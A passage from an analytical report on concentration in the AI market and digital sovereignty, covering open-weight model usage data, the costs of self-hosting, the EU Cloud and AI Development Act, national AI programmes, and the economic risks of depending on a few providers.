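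Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store that month. Muse's users can still shop there themselves, so the block limits how far an agent can come between people and their purchases. If a large share of customers came through one or two agents, Amazon might block those agents and still keep most of its sales, but few other shops could. A small kettle shop would probably have to accept whatever terms the agents' owners set.

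## Open-weight models as an alternative to the main providers

A company or government that dislikes a provider's terms can often use an open-weight model instead. The developer cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded, and anyone with enough chips can host it. This is an objection to the concern about concentration, because if customers can always leave, a few providers cannot impose terms on them, and a government gains little by directing those providers.

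The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 supports the objection. Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes them as a supply that American export controls cannot reach. But a hospital could rely on these models only if it could run them and could expect good new ones to keep appearing.

### Who uses open-weight models

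*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models had led by 177 million to 97 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total in March 2026.

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a large model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far less capable than frontier models.

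Companies' own totals are harder to check. Alibaba reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February. At that rate, the total would be less than 1 billion in six months. Alibaba may have included more models or other download sites, or downloads may have risen sharply.

Chinese models also lead on other measures. Hugging Face (2026) gives them 41 per cent of a year's downloads, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44 per cent, against 28 per cent for American models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 per cent of research papers using a single family of models in 2026 used an open-weight one, and that Chinese families accounted for 60.5 per cent of that open-weight use. Zhang (2026) reports in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* that models from seven Chinese developers handled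 83 per cent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November.

| Measure of open-weight use | Chinese models' share | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of language models to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 56% | Automated downloads of small models |
| Downloads over a year (Hugging Face) | 41% | Many models have no clear country |
| Research papers, 2026 (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | 60.5% | Researchers often need models they can modify |
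| OpenRouter tokens, year to November 2026 (Zhang) | At least 83% | Agents process the same text repeatedly |

Spending records from companies suggest much lower use. Ramp found that 6.1 per cent of its business customers that bought AI paid for a platform serving open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January (Fortune, 2026). Yet Chinese models accounted for about 58 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in July, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Both figures can be right if a small group of companies uses these models very heavily. Ramp's figure also leaves out companies that run a model on their own machines or get one inside another product.

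These figures mostly concern software makers and researchers. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in Momentic's comparison, has 3.5 per cent of web visits. An open-weight model does not bring its host users or a place on their phones.

### American providers' falling share of tokens

Reports of a steep fall in American providers' share rely largely on OpenRouter's data. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the top five models on the platform by weekly tokens were all Chinese. *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), from the little-known tracking site CodeSOTA, calculated that Chinese developers' share had risen from 15 to 52 per cent in a year, but it counted only the nine largest developers.

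Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter depends heavily on which total it is measured against. In the week to 22 November, they had 85 per cent of the tokens that went to the nine most popular models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Those nine handled only 62 per cent of all tokens, so the Chinese models among them had 53 per cent of the total. Yicai Global notes that the data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and consumer apps, through which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do most of their business.

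OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* shows that closed models' share of tokens on the platform fell from 69 to 22 per cent in a year. Use of these models still rose about fifteenfold, from roughly 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, because total weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion.

Much of that growth comes from agents. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step, so the model can read the same text a hundred times during a long task. By November agents accounted for 79 per cent of tokens. Zhang reports that 91 per cent of the text they sent was cached, meaning the host had already processed it and charged much less for it. Token counts therefore exaggerate how much work has moved to open-weight models. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, since they cost far more per token.

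Spending on programming is better evidence that customers have moved. Anthropic's share of programming spending on OpenRouter fell from 76 per cent in January to 39 per cent in November. Three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, together reached 34 per cent, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. Total spending on the platform grew more than eightfold between January and November, so Anthropic's programming revenue there probably still rose.

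Open and closed models may also serve rather separate markets. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, estimates that a 10 per cent rise in one product's price would increase usage of another product in the same group, open or closed, by about 1.3 per cent, and usage of a product in the other group by less than 0.1 per cent. These estimates suggest that much of the early growth in open-model use came from new work, such as cheap agents, more than from customers abandoning closed models. However, the data end in February 2026, before most of the shift in programming, and the estimates depend on an assumed size for the market outside OpenRouter.

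### How far behind they are

In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index combining many benchmarks to estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is now over a year old, and the gap varies widely between tasks.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put the average performance gap between open-weight and closed models at only 3 per cent in 2026. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent and the best open model 67.9, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. The open model failed almost twice as often. Open-weight models are even further behind the stronger models that leading developers have not released.

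Many customers don't need the most capable model. Of the ten highest-ranked models on one widely used intelligence index, only two, both from Anthropic, had more than 1 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in November. Being a few months behind the best models matters little to a company sorting invoices, but it could matter a great deal to a security agency racing attackers to find software flaws.

### What it takes to run one

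The first requirement is memory, because the chips must hold all of a model's parameters. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, it needs 671 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. A server with eight newer H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves room for users' conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter needs only 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop.

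At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per H200, renting a server with eight H200s costs about $210,000 a year. A hospital would need a second server in case the first failed. Hosts on OpenRouter charge an average of about $0.02 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the platform's most popular models, so a customer that used 10 billion tokens a month would pay only about $2,400 a year. Running one's own server therefore makes sense mainly for very heavy users or those willing to pay for control.

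Staff may be a bigger obstacle than chips to running an open-weight model. Staff have to install and update the software that runs the model, test each new version, and add safeguards that a closed provider would include. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, reports that businesses still favour closed models because deployment, support and governance are easier.

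Most customers can avoid this work by paying a specialist host. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and 50 of them offer the same version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If one closes or raises its price, a customer can move to another within minutes. The most expensive host charges 17 times as much as the cheapest, so the hosts are not perfect substitutes. OpenRouter is an American company, so a customer who uses it to reach a European host still depends on an American intermediary.

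### A Chinese model on a European server

Suppose a French hospital uses a DeepSeek model, which a French company hosts in Paris on Nvidia chips. China, the United States and France each have some power over part of this service.

France can stop the service most easily, because it can order the host to shut down. China cannot withdraw the copy in Paris, but it could prevent DeepSeek from publishing the next version. The United States cannot switch off the chips by changing its export rules, and Nvidia says they contain no kill switch. The US government could refuse licences for replacement chips or impose sanctions on the host. Under sanctions, the host would lose access to American software and perhaps its bank. Such measures would probably take months to stop the service, whereas Fable 5 went offline within hours.

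The hospital's data go to the host, and a French court can order the host to hand them over. DeepSeek receives nothing unless the host's software sends it something, so the Chinese government has no ordinary legal route to the data. If the hospital used DeepSeek's own app, the data would go to servers in China. If an American cloud company owns the server in Paris, American courts can also demand the data under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that covers data such companies control abroad.

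China has more influence over the answers, because DeepSeek's R1 model keeps what it learned in training. Moving it to a new host removes any filter that ran on DeepSeek's servers, but not R1's learned tendency to give answers that match Chinese government positions.

Retraining can remove some of the censorship from an open-weight model. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched a smaller model in the same series for subjects it refused to discuss. The uncompressed model resisted censorship, but refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions reappeared in a compressed copy. Hosts often compress models to save memory, so a host could bring back refusals that retraining had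 removed.

Perplexity also had to know which subjects to correct. A subtler preference, such as one Qwen model's tendency to side with China in stories about international conflicts, would be easier to miss. Such a preference might also spread to other products. People had published 151,448 models derived from Qwen by August 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. A customer may not know that a product with another name is built on one of them.

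### Whether new releases will continue

Users can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but they usually want a newer one before long. In November, 84 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models less than three months old. If developers stopped publishing new weights, existing copies would keep working but gradually become less competitive. Open-weight models therefore protect customers better against a sudden cut-off than against a lasting one.

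Few developers supply the models on which others build. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analysed 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were adaptations by the wider community. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek had 46 per cent of open-weight tokens and 31 per cent of open-weight spending over the year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). By November its token share had reached 65 per cent. That share alone adds 4,225 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, more than the total for chatbot visits.

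These leads can disappear quickly. DeepSeek's share had been only 17 per cent in March, when MiniMax, another Chinese developer, overtook it. Meta's Llama models once had a third of open-weight usage on OpenRouter and now have less than 0.1 per cent. Customers switched to other models when Meta fell behind, but most of those models came from companies subject to the Chinese government.

The Chinese government currently encourages open releases. UC Today reports that its AI-Plus policy promotes them as a way to win users abroad and reduce dependence on American technology. The policy could change if Chinese leaders came to see their best models as too valuable or too dangerous to give away. The government set a precedent for such restrictions in 2020, when it put recommendation algorithms, such as TikTok's, under export control.

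Developers also have commercial reasons to stop releasing open models, which earn only 4 per cent of the revenue by Mozilla's estimate. When 50 companies host DeepSeek's model, most of the customers' payments can go to businesses that did not pay to train it. Alibaba kept Qwen3 Max, its largest model of 2025, closed while releasing smaller ones. Mark Zuckerberg, long the best-known American advocate of open models, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

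American chip rules could slow the releases that remain. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major models to double to a year if it can't rent chips overseas. Its newest model would then be about six months old on average, instead of three. Other Chinese developers could partly make up for the delay, though the same rules may affect them.

Governments can also restrict the use of Chinese models. In early 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The Italian order applied to DeepSeek's own service, so it did not prevent a European company from hosting the weights. A ban on the weights would be harder to enforce against private users, but banks, hospitals and government offices would probably obey it.

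American open-weight models would be the most obvious replacements. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as the benchmark they used for models of that size and age. Europe has Mistral, but European models' share of new adaptations on Hugging Face fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026.

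## What governments mean by digital sovereignty, and what they have done

A government that fears losing access to foreign AI can host an open-weight model, pay domestic companies to build an alternative, or bargain with the foreign supplier for better terms. Politicians call all of these digital sovereignty. Broadly, the term means a state's ability to choose, control and replace the digital services it depends on, but it often has a narrower meaning in laws and speeches.

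The EU's research centre defines digital sovereignty as "strategic independence in the digital domain while remaining open and connected", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). This definition leaves open how much independence is enough. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports that the head of Gaia-X, a European project to link cloud providers, admitted there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means". The European Commission's June 2026 proposal for a law on the subject used the word "sovereignty" 72 times without defining it, according to Szczepanski (2026), *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*.

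### Four meanings

Governments use "sovereignty" for any of four properties of a service: it keeps data in the country, foreign governments cannot give it orders, its owners are domestic, and its customers can easily leave. A service can have some of these properties without the others.

Keeping data at home is the easiest form of digital sovereignty to arrange, because American cloud companies already have data centres in Europe. But it does not protect the data from American law. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that this had never happened.

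Legal immunity means no foreign government can order the provider to hand over data or stop the service. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. In December 2025 France's cybersecurity agency gave S3NS the SecNumCloud label, which requires protection against non-European law. But S3NS depends on Google for updates, and a customer that builds its software around Google's tools would struggle to move to a different kind of cloud.

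A domestically owned provider can still face foreign demands for data if it operates abroad, because courts there can put pressure on it. OVHcloud is a French company with a subsidiary in Canada. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for customer data that OVHcloud held on servers in France, Britain and Australia, although French law restricts handing such data directly to foreign authorities.

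The ability to switch can exist without the other three. A software company in Berlin that has tested its product with Claude, GPT and Gemini can switch from any one of them to another within hours. But its data still goes to American companies, and an order covering all American providers would cut off all three models.

The European Commission (2025) drew similar distinctions in a presentation on its AI plans, listing lock-in, access to data under foreign law, and operational autonomy as separate concerns. None of the four properties is about what a model tells its users.

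### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

European cloud companies' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed about the same since, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three hyperscalers from outside the EU have over 70 per cent. Raconteur repeats a different estimate, a fall from 26 to 10 per cent between 2017 and 2020. Both can be right only if European companies regained share between 2020 and 2022, so the estimates probably define the market differently. Revenue can also grow while share falls. If the market quadrupled while the share went from 29 to 15 per cent, European companies' revenue would have roughly doubled.

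The Commission proposed the act on 3 June 2026. Its main instrument is a set of four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The levels are cumulative, so a service at level 3 must also meet the requirements of levels 1 and 2. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the scheme extends ideas member states have already tried, notably France's SecNumCloud. The table is based on the account in Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington.

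| Level | Main requirements | Can an American-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | Yes |
| 2 | Staff who run the service also in the EU; an EU cybersecurity certificate; safeguards against foreign access to data, interruptions, sanctions and trade controls | Possibly, if an auditor accepts its safeguards |
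| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as an "associated" country |
| 4 | Ownership and control in the EU without exception; no foreign control over the development of any software component | No |

Level 1 roughly matches the first meaning of sovereignty, level 2 the second and level 3 the third. Level 4 adds a requirement for control of the software, which a service like S3NS would struggle to meet because Google develops its software. No level measures how easily a customer can leave. An earlier EU law, the Data Act, deals with switching between clouds, and the new proposal only asks governments to consider using several suppliers. The level 1 rule about software flaws is probably aimed at Chinese companies, because since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours.

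#### Whom it binds

The act would require public bodies and EU institutions to choose at least level 1 when they buy cloud services for their own use. Within a year of the act taking effect, each member state would have to identify public activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as energy, health care, defence, policing and justice, and decide which of the three higher levels each activity needs. A public body whose current service falls short would have to switch to another within 12 months. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make some of these assessments compulsory.

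The act would not require ordinary businesses or consumers to change what they do. It would not affect which chatbot an Italian uses to follow the news, so it has little direct bearing on the premise that people get their news, send messages and make purchases through AI providers.

A provider applying for level 1 assesses itself. For the higher levels, it must pay an independent auditor and have the result reviewed every year. The national authority then has 60 days to examine the evidence, and other member states have 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides.

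Public bodies can ignore the levels in exceptional cases, including when no recognised service meets their needs or the cost would be disproportionate. If the most capable AI models are available only through American companies' own services, a public body that needs one can plausibly argue that no recognised service meets its needs.

#### How it treats foreign providers

The Commission could let providers from an associated country qualify for level 3. The country would have to protect personal data adequately, keep its market open to European cloud companies and give them equal access to public contracts. It must also have no legal way to make a provider interrupt its service, withhold state-of-the-art technology, or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise.

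On a plain reading, the United States fails this test. The order against Fable 5 and the sanctions against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor both relied on the kind of powers the act describes. But the Commission would decide, possibly during trade negotiations with Washington. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a critique by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) for the Open Future foundation, recommends that the Commission consult the public first and publish its assessment of each condition.

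A milder preference would apply to purchases of innovative cloud services and AI systems. Buyers would have to award points for "Union added value", such as using European software or hardware. Inside Global Tech reports that the act's recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120. A European bidder that got all 15 would still lose to a foreign bidder that got none but scored 16 points more on price and quality.

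#### New capacity and the act's progress

The act also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Each country that is adding data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where officials would have to decide on permits within 12 months. The act would give selected frontier AI projects access to public computing power and let governments share idle machines.

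The European Commission expects to need about €35 million from the EU budget between 2028 and 2034, plus €54 million in fees from participating public bodies, mostly to administer the act. Money for research and data centres would have to come from other EU programmes and private investors, so the act mainly redirects public purchases and speeds up construction.

The act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text. Members of the Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. If the act took effect at the end of 2027, countries would have until the end of 2028 to assess their needs, and some public bodies could still be changing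 providers at the end of 2029.

### Objections to the European approach

Warso and Irion expect the act to preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70 per cent of public-sector activities would need only level 1, which American companies can meet from their European data centres. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" products involving American hyperscalers. Public bodies might also treat the required level as sufficient and not seek a higher one.

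The act could even deepen dependence. A ministry that hesitates to use an American cloud today might feel safer once the service has official recognition. Connect Europe (2026), the trade association for European telecoms operators, some of which sell cloud services, supports the act but warns that a few large actors could mobilise resources in the acceleration zones on a scale that smaller ones can't match. If American hyperscalers built most of the new data centres, Europe would have more computing power at home but still rely on the same companies to run it.

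Supporters of the audits argue that public buyers currently have no common way to tell which products offer real protection. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) reports that cloud and AI providers welcomed the audits as a way to end "sovereign-washing", the practice of selling an ordinary service as a sovereign one. Audits would help if they were strict, but the weak point is level 2, where an auditor has to judge whether a subsidiary's safeguards would hold up against an order to its American parent.

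The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that critics of the Cloud and AI Development Act, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and fear losing access to the market. The Commission's own quality reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the study behind the proposal a negative second opinion in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The board accepted a revised version in May but asked for further improvements.

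#### Missing chips and models

Another objection is that Europe cannot be sovereign over services whose main components come from elsewhere. European clouds run on Nvidia chips, and Europe has few developers near the frontier. Warso and Irion criticise the act for assessing dependence on foreign software but not hardware. A cloud that runs on American processors could therefore reach level 4.

This is a serious gap, but installed chips would keep working after an export ban, so a European cloud with American chips would give Europe time to respond, perhaps a few years. Such a cloud would not let Europe train frontier models if the United States stopped supplying chips, and the missing models may be harder to replace than the missing data centres.

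Other countries also depend on Europe. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Europe could withhold these machines, but it would suffer too, because they contain American components and the chips they make go into European products.

#### Bargaining power within an alliance

A country can get better terms from foreign providers by having an alternative, even if it never switches. Suppose it would cost a ministry €150 million to leave its American cloud provider. Over a five-year contract, the provider could charge up to €30 million a year more than a rival before leaving became worthwhile. If the ministry reduced the cost of leaving to €25 million by paying for tested backups and portable software, the provider could charge only up to €5 million a year more than a rival.

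The European Commission makes the same argument at a larger scale, claiming that the act could increase member states' collective bargaining power. The EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to its open-source strategy, as quoted by Inside Global Tech, which potentially gives member states considerable power as customers. Moving a tenth of that spending would cost American companies about €26 billion a year in sales. However, the act does not cover most of this spending, and an American president determined to make a political point might accept the loss.

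Bargaining can also provoke retaliation. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the United States has stepped up pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. A government that relies on American troops as well as American software may decide that a dispute over the software is too risky. For such a government, an alternative cloud is more useful against limited threats, such as a price rise or a ban on one product, than in a general breakdown of relations.

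#### Replacing one dominant provider with another

Whether the act would reduce concentration depends on the market measured. If European companies took sales from the three largest hyperscalers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole European cloud market would probably fall. The index could rise in the protected part of the market. If only two companies qualified for level 4, the index for that level would be at least 5,000. The proposal tries to prevent this by automatically recognising small companies' self-assessments for level 1 and by aiming to award a quarter of public cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized firms.

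European ownership may also bring a provider closer to a European government. The French state holds about 23 per cent of Orange, which part-owns a sovereign cloud based on Microsoft's software, and the German state holds about 28 per cent of Deutsche Telekom. A hospital might reasonably prefer such a provider because its own government wants the hospital to stay open, but a journalist investigating that government might feel safer with a foreign one. No one government controls every EU provider, which gives Europe some protection against control by a single government, but this protection would weaken if each country bought only from its own national champion.

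### National programmes outside the EU

Many governments are paying for their own AI capacity. The table compares five programmes, most of which began in 2024 or 2025. The sums are not directly comparable, since some cover chip factories and others cover only computing time for researchers and startups.

| Country | Public money or agreement | Early results | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
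| China | Chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion); AI fund of 60 billion yuan | Domestic AI chips; many competitive model developers | Much of the most advanced chipmaking equipment |
| India | ₹104 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years | About 38,000 AI processors at subsidised prices; language models from Sarvam AI | Most processors and the most popular chatbots |
| United Arab Emirates | Agreement with the United States on a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus | US approval in November 2025 for up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for the state-linked company G42 | Chips, export permission and major tenants |
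| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, besides spending on public supercomputers | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips | Chips and most commercial clouds and models |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing power | C$240 million for the model developer Cohere | Chips and part of the data-centre supply |

#### China

China has gone furthest in replacing foreign AI. It has its own chatbots, models, clouds and chips, and in late 2025 officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. The policy has drawbacks. American export controls have kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the best manufacturing equipment, and developers such as Moonshot still want to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

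China has removed much of its dependence on American AI providers by creating several domestic ones that are closer to the government. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete hard and none dominates, so a customer who dislikes one can switch to another. But all of them must obey the same content rules when they serve the Chinese public, so political authority over the market is almost completely concentrated.

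#### India

India's programme mainly lowers the price of computing power, so that startups and researchers can rent processors for less than a dollar an hour. The government has also selected companies, including Sarvam AI, to build models for Indian languages. Because the programme supports several developers and does not require everyone to use their models, any effect it has on concentration should be to reduce it.

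The effect of India's public programme may be small next to that of private American investment. In late 2025 Google announced plans to invest $15 billion in an Indian data-centre hub, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for cloud and AI. Together, these plans are worth 26 times the public programme. OpenAI also offered Indian users a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google gave its paid Gemini service to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile operator. Subsidised startups find it hard to compete with free services from such large companies, even if their models are better at Tamil or Marathi.

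#### The Gulf states

Gulf governments have money and energy but few frontier developers, and they have chosen closer ties with American companies. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed on a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The Emirati company G42 is building the first large part, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, at the same time as it approved chip sales to G42.

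The deals required a choice between American and Chinese suppliers. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its investments in China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones they were building at home. In return they get chips, a place in the supply chain, and influence through shares in companies such as OpenAI.

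These agreements keep data in the region, but the American government decides how many chips arrive, and American companies operate much of the service. The agreements mainly add locations for existing providers. The state-linked companies also gain power at home, so residents could come to depend on both an American developer and a company close to their own rulers. Abu Dhabi's open-weight Falcon models give the Emirates a modest alternative.

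#### Britain, Canada and South Korea

Britain pays for some public computing capacity and relies on American investment for the rest. In September 2025 American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion there, most of it from Microsoft, as the two governments signed a technology agreement. The US government paused talks on that agreement in December because of trade disputes. The pause showed that an ally can lose leverage by making its AI plans depend on American goodwill, although it did not shut down British data centres. Public computers such as Isambard-AI give British researchers an alternative, but they are too small to meet the country's daily demand for AI.

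Canada directly supports a domestic developer, Cohere, with C$240 million towards the cost of a data centre. Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments and lets them run the models on their own machines, so it is a real alternative to foreign suppliers of models. But the data centre involves CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and uses American chips, so the subsidy adds a competitor without making Canada independent. The money also gives Cohere a reason to stay on good terms with the Canadian government, although this is a far weaker tie than state ownership.

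South Korea has tried to define independence more strictly. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete for support to build national foundation models. The following January it dropped two, including the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen family. Using an existing open-weight component is cheaper than developing one, but in this case it made a "sovereign" model partly Chinese in origin. The competition encouraged several developers at first and then deliberately cut the number it supported, so its long-term effect on concentration depends on whether the losers can survive without public help.

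### American exports and Pax Silica

The United States wants its allies to buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete AI packages, often called the American "stack". A package includes chips, data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions, and the government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order presents this as a way to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

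A package could be the quickest way for a country with no data centres to get a working service, but it can also be harder to leave than separate products. Suppose a health ministry buys chips, cloud, models and medical software as one system. If it later found a better model from another supplier, it would have to check whether the security system and applications still worked with it. The programme would preserve more competition if buyers could replace each component separately.

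Exporting the stack could let several American companies compete abroad, which would reduce concentration by company while increasing it by country. It also gives the US government more leverage over each buyer, since both the original equipment and its replacements may need export permission. A buyer that depends on Chinese technology would come to depend on a different foreign government. One that uses both American and Chinese suppliers would lose some of its ability to use the competition between them in negotiations.

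Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of this strategy. The United States launched it in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, India in February and the EU in June.

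The members supply different parts of the AI supply chain. Japan makes chemicals and materials for chipmaking, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory that AI chips need, and the Gulf states can provide energy and capital. Cooperation could help them avoid shortages and depend less on China, which refines most of the world's rare earths. It could also reduce concentration in the parts of the chain that China dominates, if members paid for new mines and refineries.

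The arrangement offers less protection against the United States itself. The declaration is a political commitment and does not give members a right to American models. Britain, Japan and South Korea had been members for six months when the order of June 2026 barred their citizens from Fable 5. Their companies supply components or skills that American AI firms would struggle to replace quickly, so the three countries might together negotiate guaranteed access or a notice period before a cut-off. A country that threatened to withhold supplies on its own would risk being the first to lose orders.

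## What concentration would cost, and what could be gained from it

A government that builds its own AI spends money duplicating what foreign providers already have. Whether that money is well spent depends on how much harm relying on a few providers would do. Critics of concentration fear that countries that import AI would lose money, that everyone would suffer the same failures at once, and that whoever controlled the providers would become too powerful. Others think a few providers might be easier to keep safe.

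All of these effects grow with the importance of AI. Korinek and Vipra cite projections that generative AI may underpin 7 to 10 per cent of the world's economic output within a decade, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add only 0.07 per cent a year to growth. They write that if the pessimists are right, concentration in AI will have little economic importance.

### Profits and prices

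The economic argument against concentration is that countries without strong AI companies have to import AI, providers charge more than the service costs them, and most of the profit stays in the providers' home countries. The OECD says importers can still become more productive, but expects them to capture only a limited share of the profits from developing AI. It adds that dependence exposes them to higher prices and to being denied access.

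How much a provider can charge depends on the customer's next best option. Suppose a leading model saves a Portuguese insurer €100 on each claim, while an open-weight model saves €80 and costs €5 to run. The open-weight model would leave the insurer €75 better off per claim, so the leading provider can charge at most €25. If the insurer had no alternative, the provider could charge almost €100. The total gain would be the same, but nearly all of it would go to the provider abroad.

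So far, competition seems to have given customers much of the benefit, since quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent in a little over two years. Some providers lose money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before (Caijing 2026, *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元*).

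These losses are only partly reassuring to importers, because customers abroad may be paying for profits at Nvidia and the hyperscalers even when the developer of the model earns nothing. Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure from other companies, many of them American. It has also committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, 13 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate.

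A better objection is that much of the spending leaves the United States. AI-related products made up 23 per cent of American goods imports in 2025, and Mexico and Taiwan together accounted for about half of US trade in them (Waugh (2026), *Trade in AI-Related Products*). Fortune (2026) reported that the US goods deficit of $1.2 trillion would have been about $194 billion smaller if trade in these products had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Federal Reserve economists (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026)), found that demand for data-centre components has raised exports from the countries that supply them.

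Trade figures record where goods come from, which is a poor guide to who profits. A server from Mexico may contain a chip that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. The server's full price counts as an import, although Nvidia may earn most of the profit. Waugh's figures also cover only goods, so they leave out the subscriptions and API fees that foreigners pay American providers. Those payments are hard to trace because a foreign company may buy AI through a local subsidiary or inside another product.

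Foreigners can also own part of a provider. Abu Dhabi's MGX has a stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, where foreign pension funds could buy them. But a fund that buys at a high price has already paid for the profits investors expect, so it gains mainly if the company does better than expected.

The argument therefore applies best to countries that buy AI services and supply little of the equipment that runs them. Even these countries can gain more than they lose if they have alternatives that keep prices down.

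### Failures that many users share

Suppose a hospital can use any of three AI services, and each is down 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down at once one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about half a minute a year. If all three run on the same model and every outage comes from a failure of that model, they are all down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

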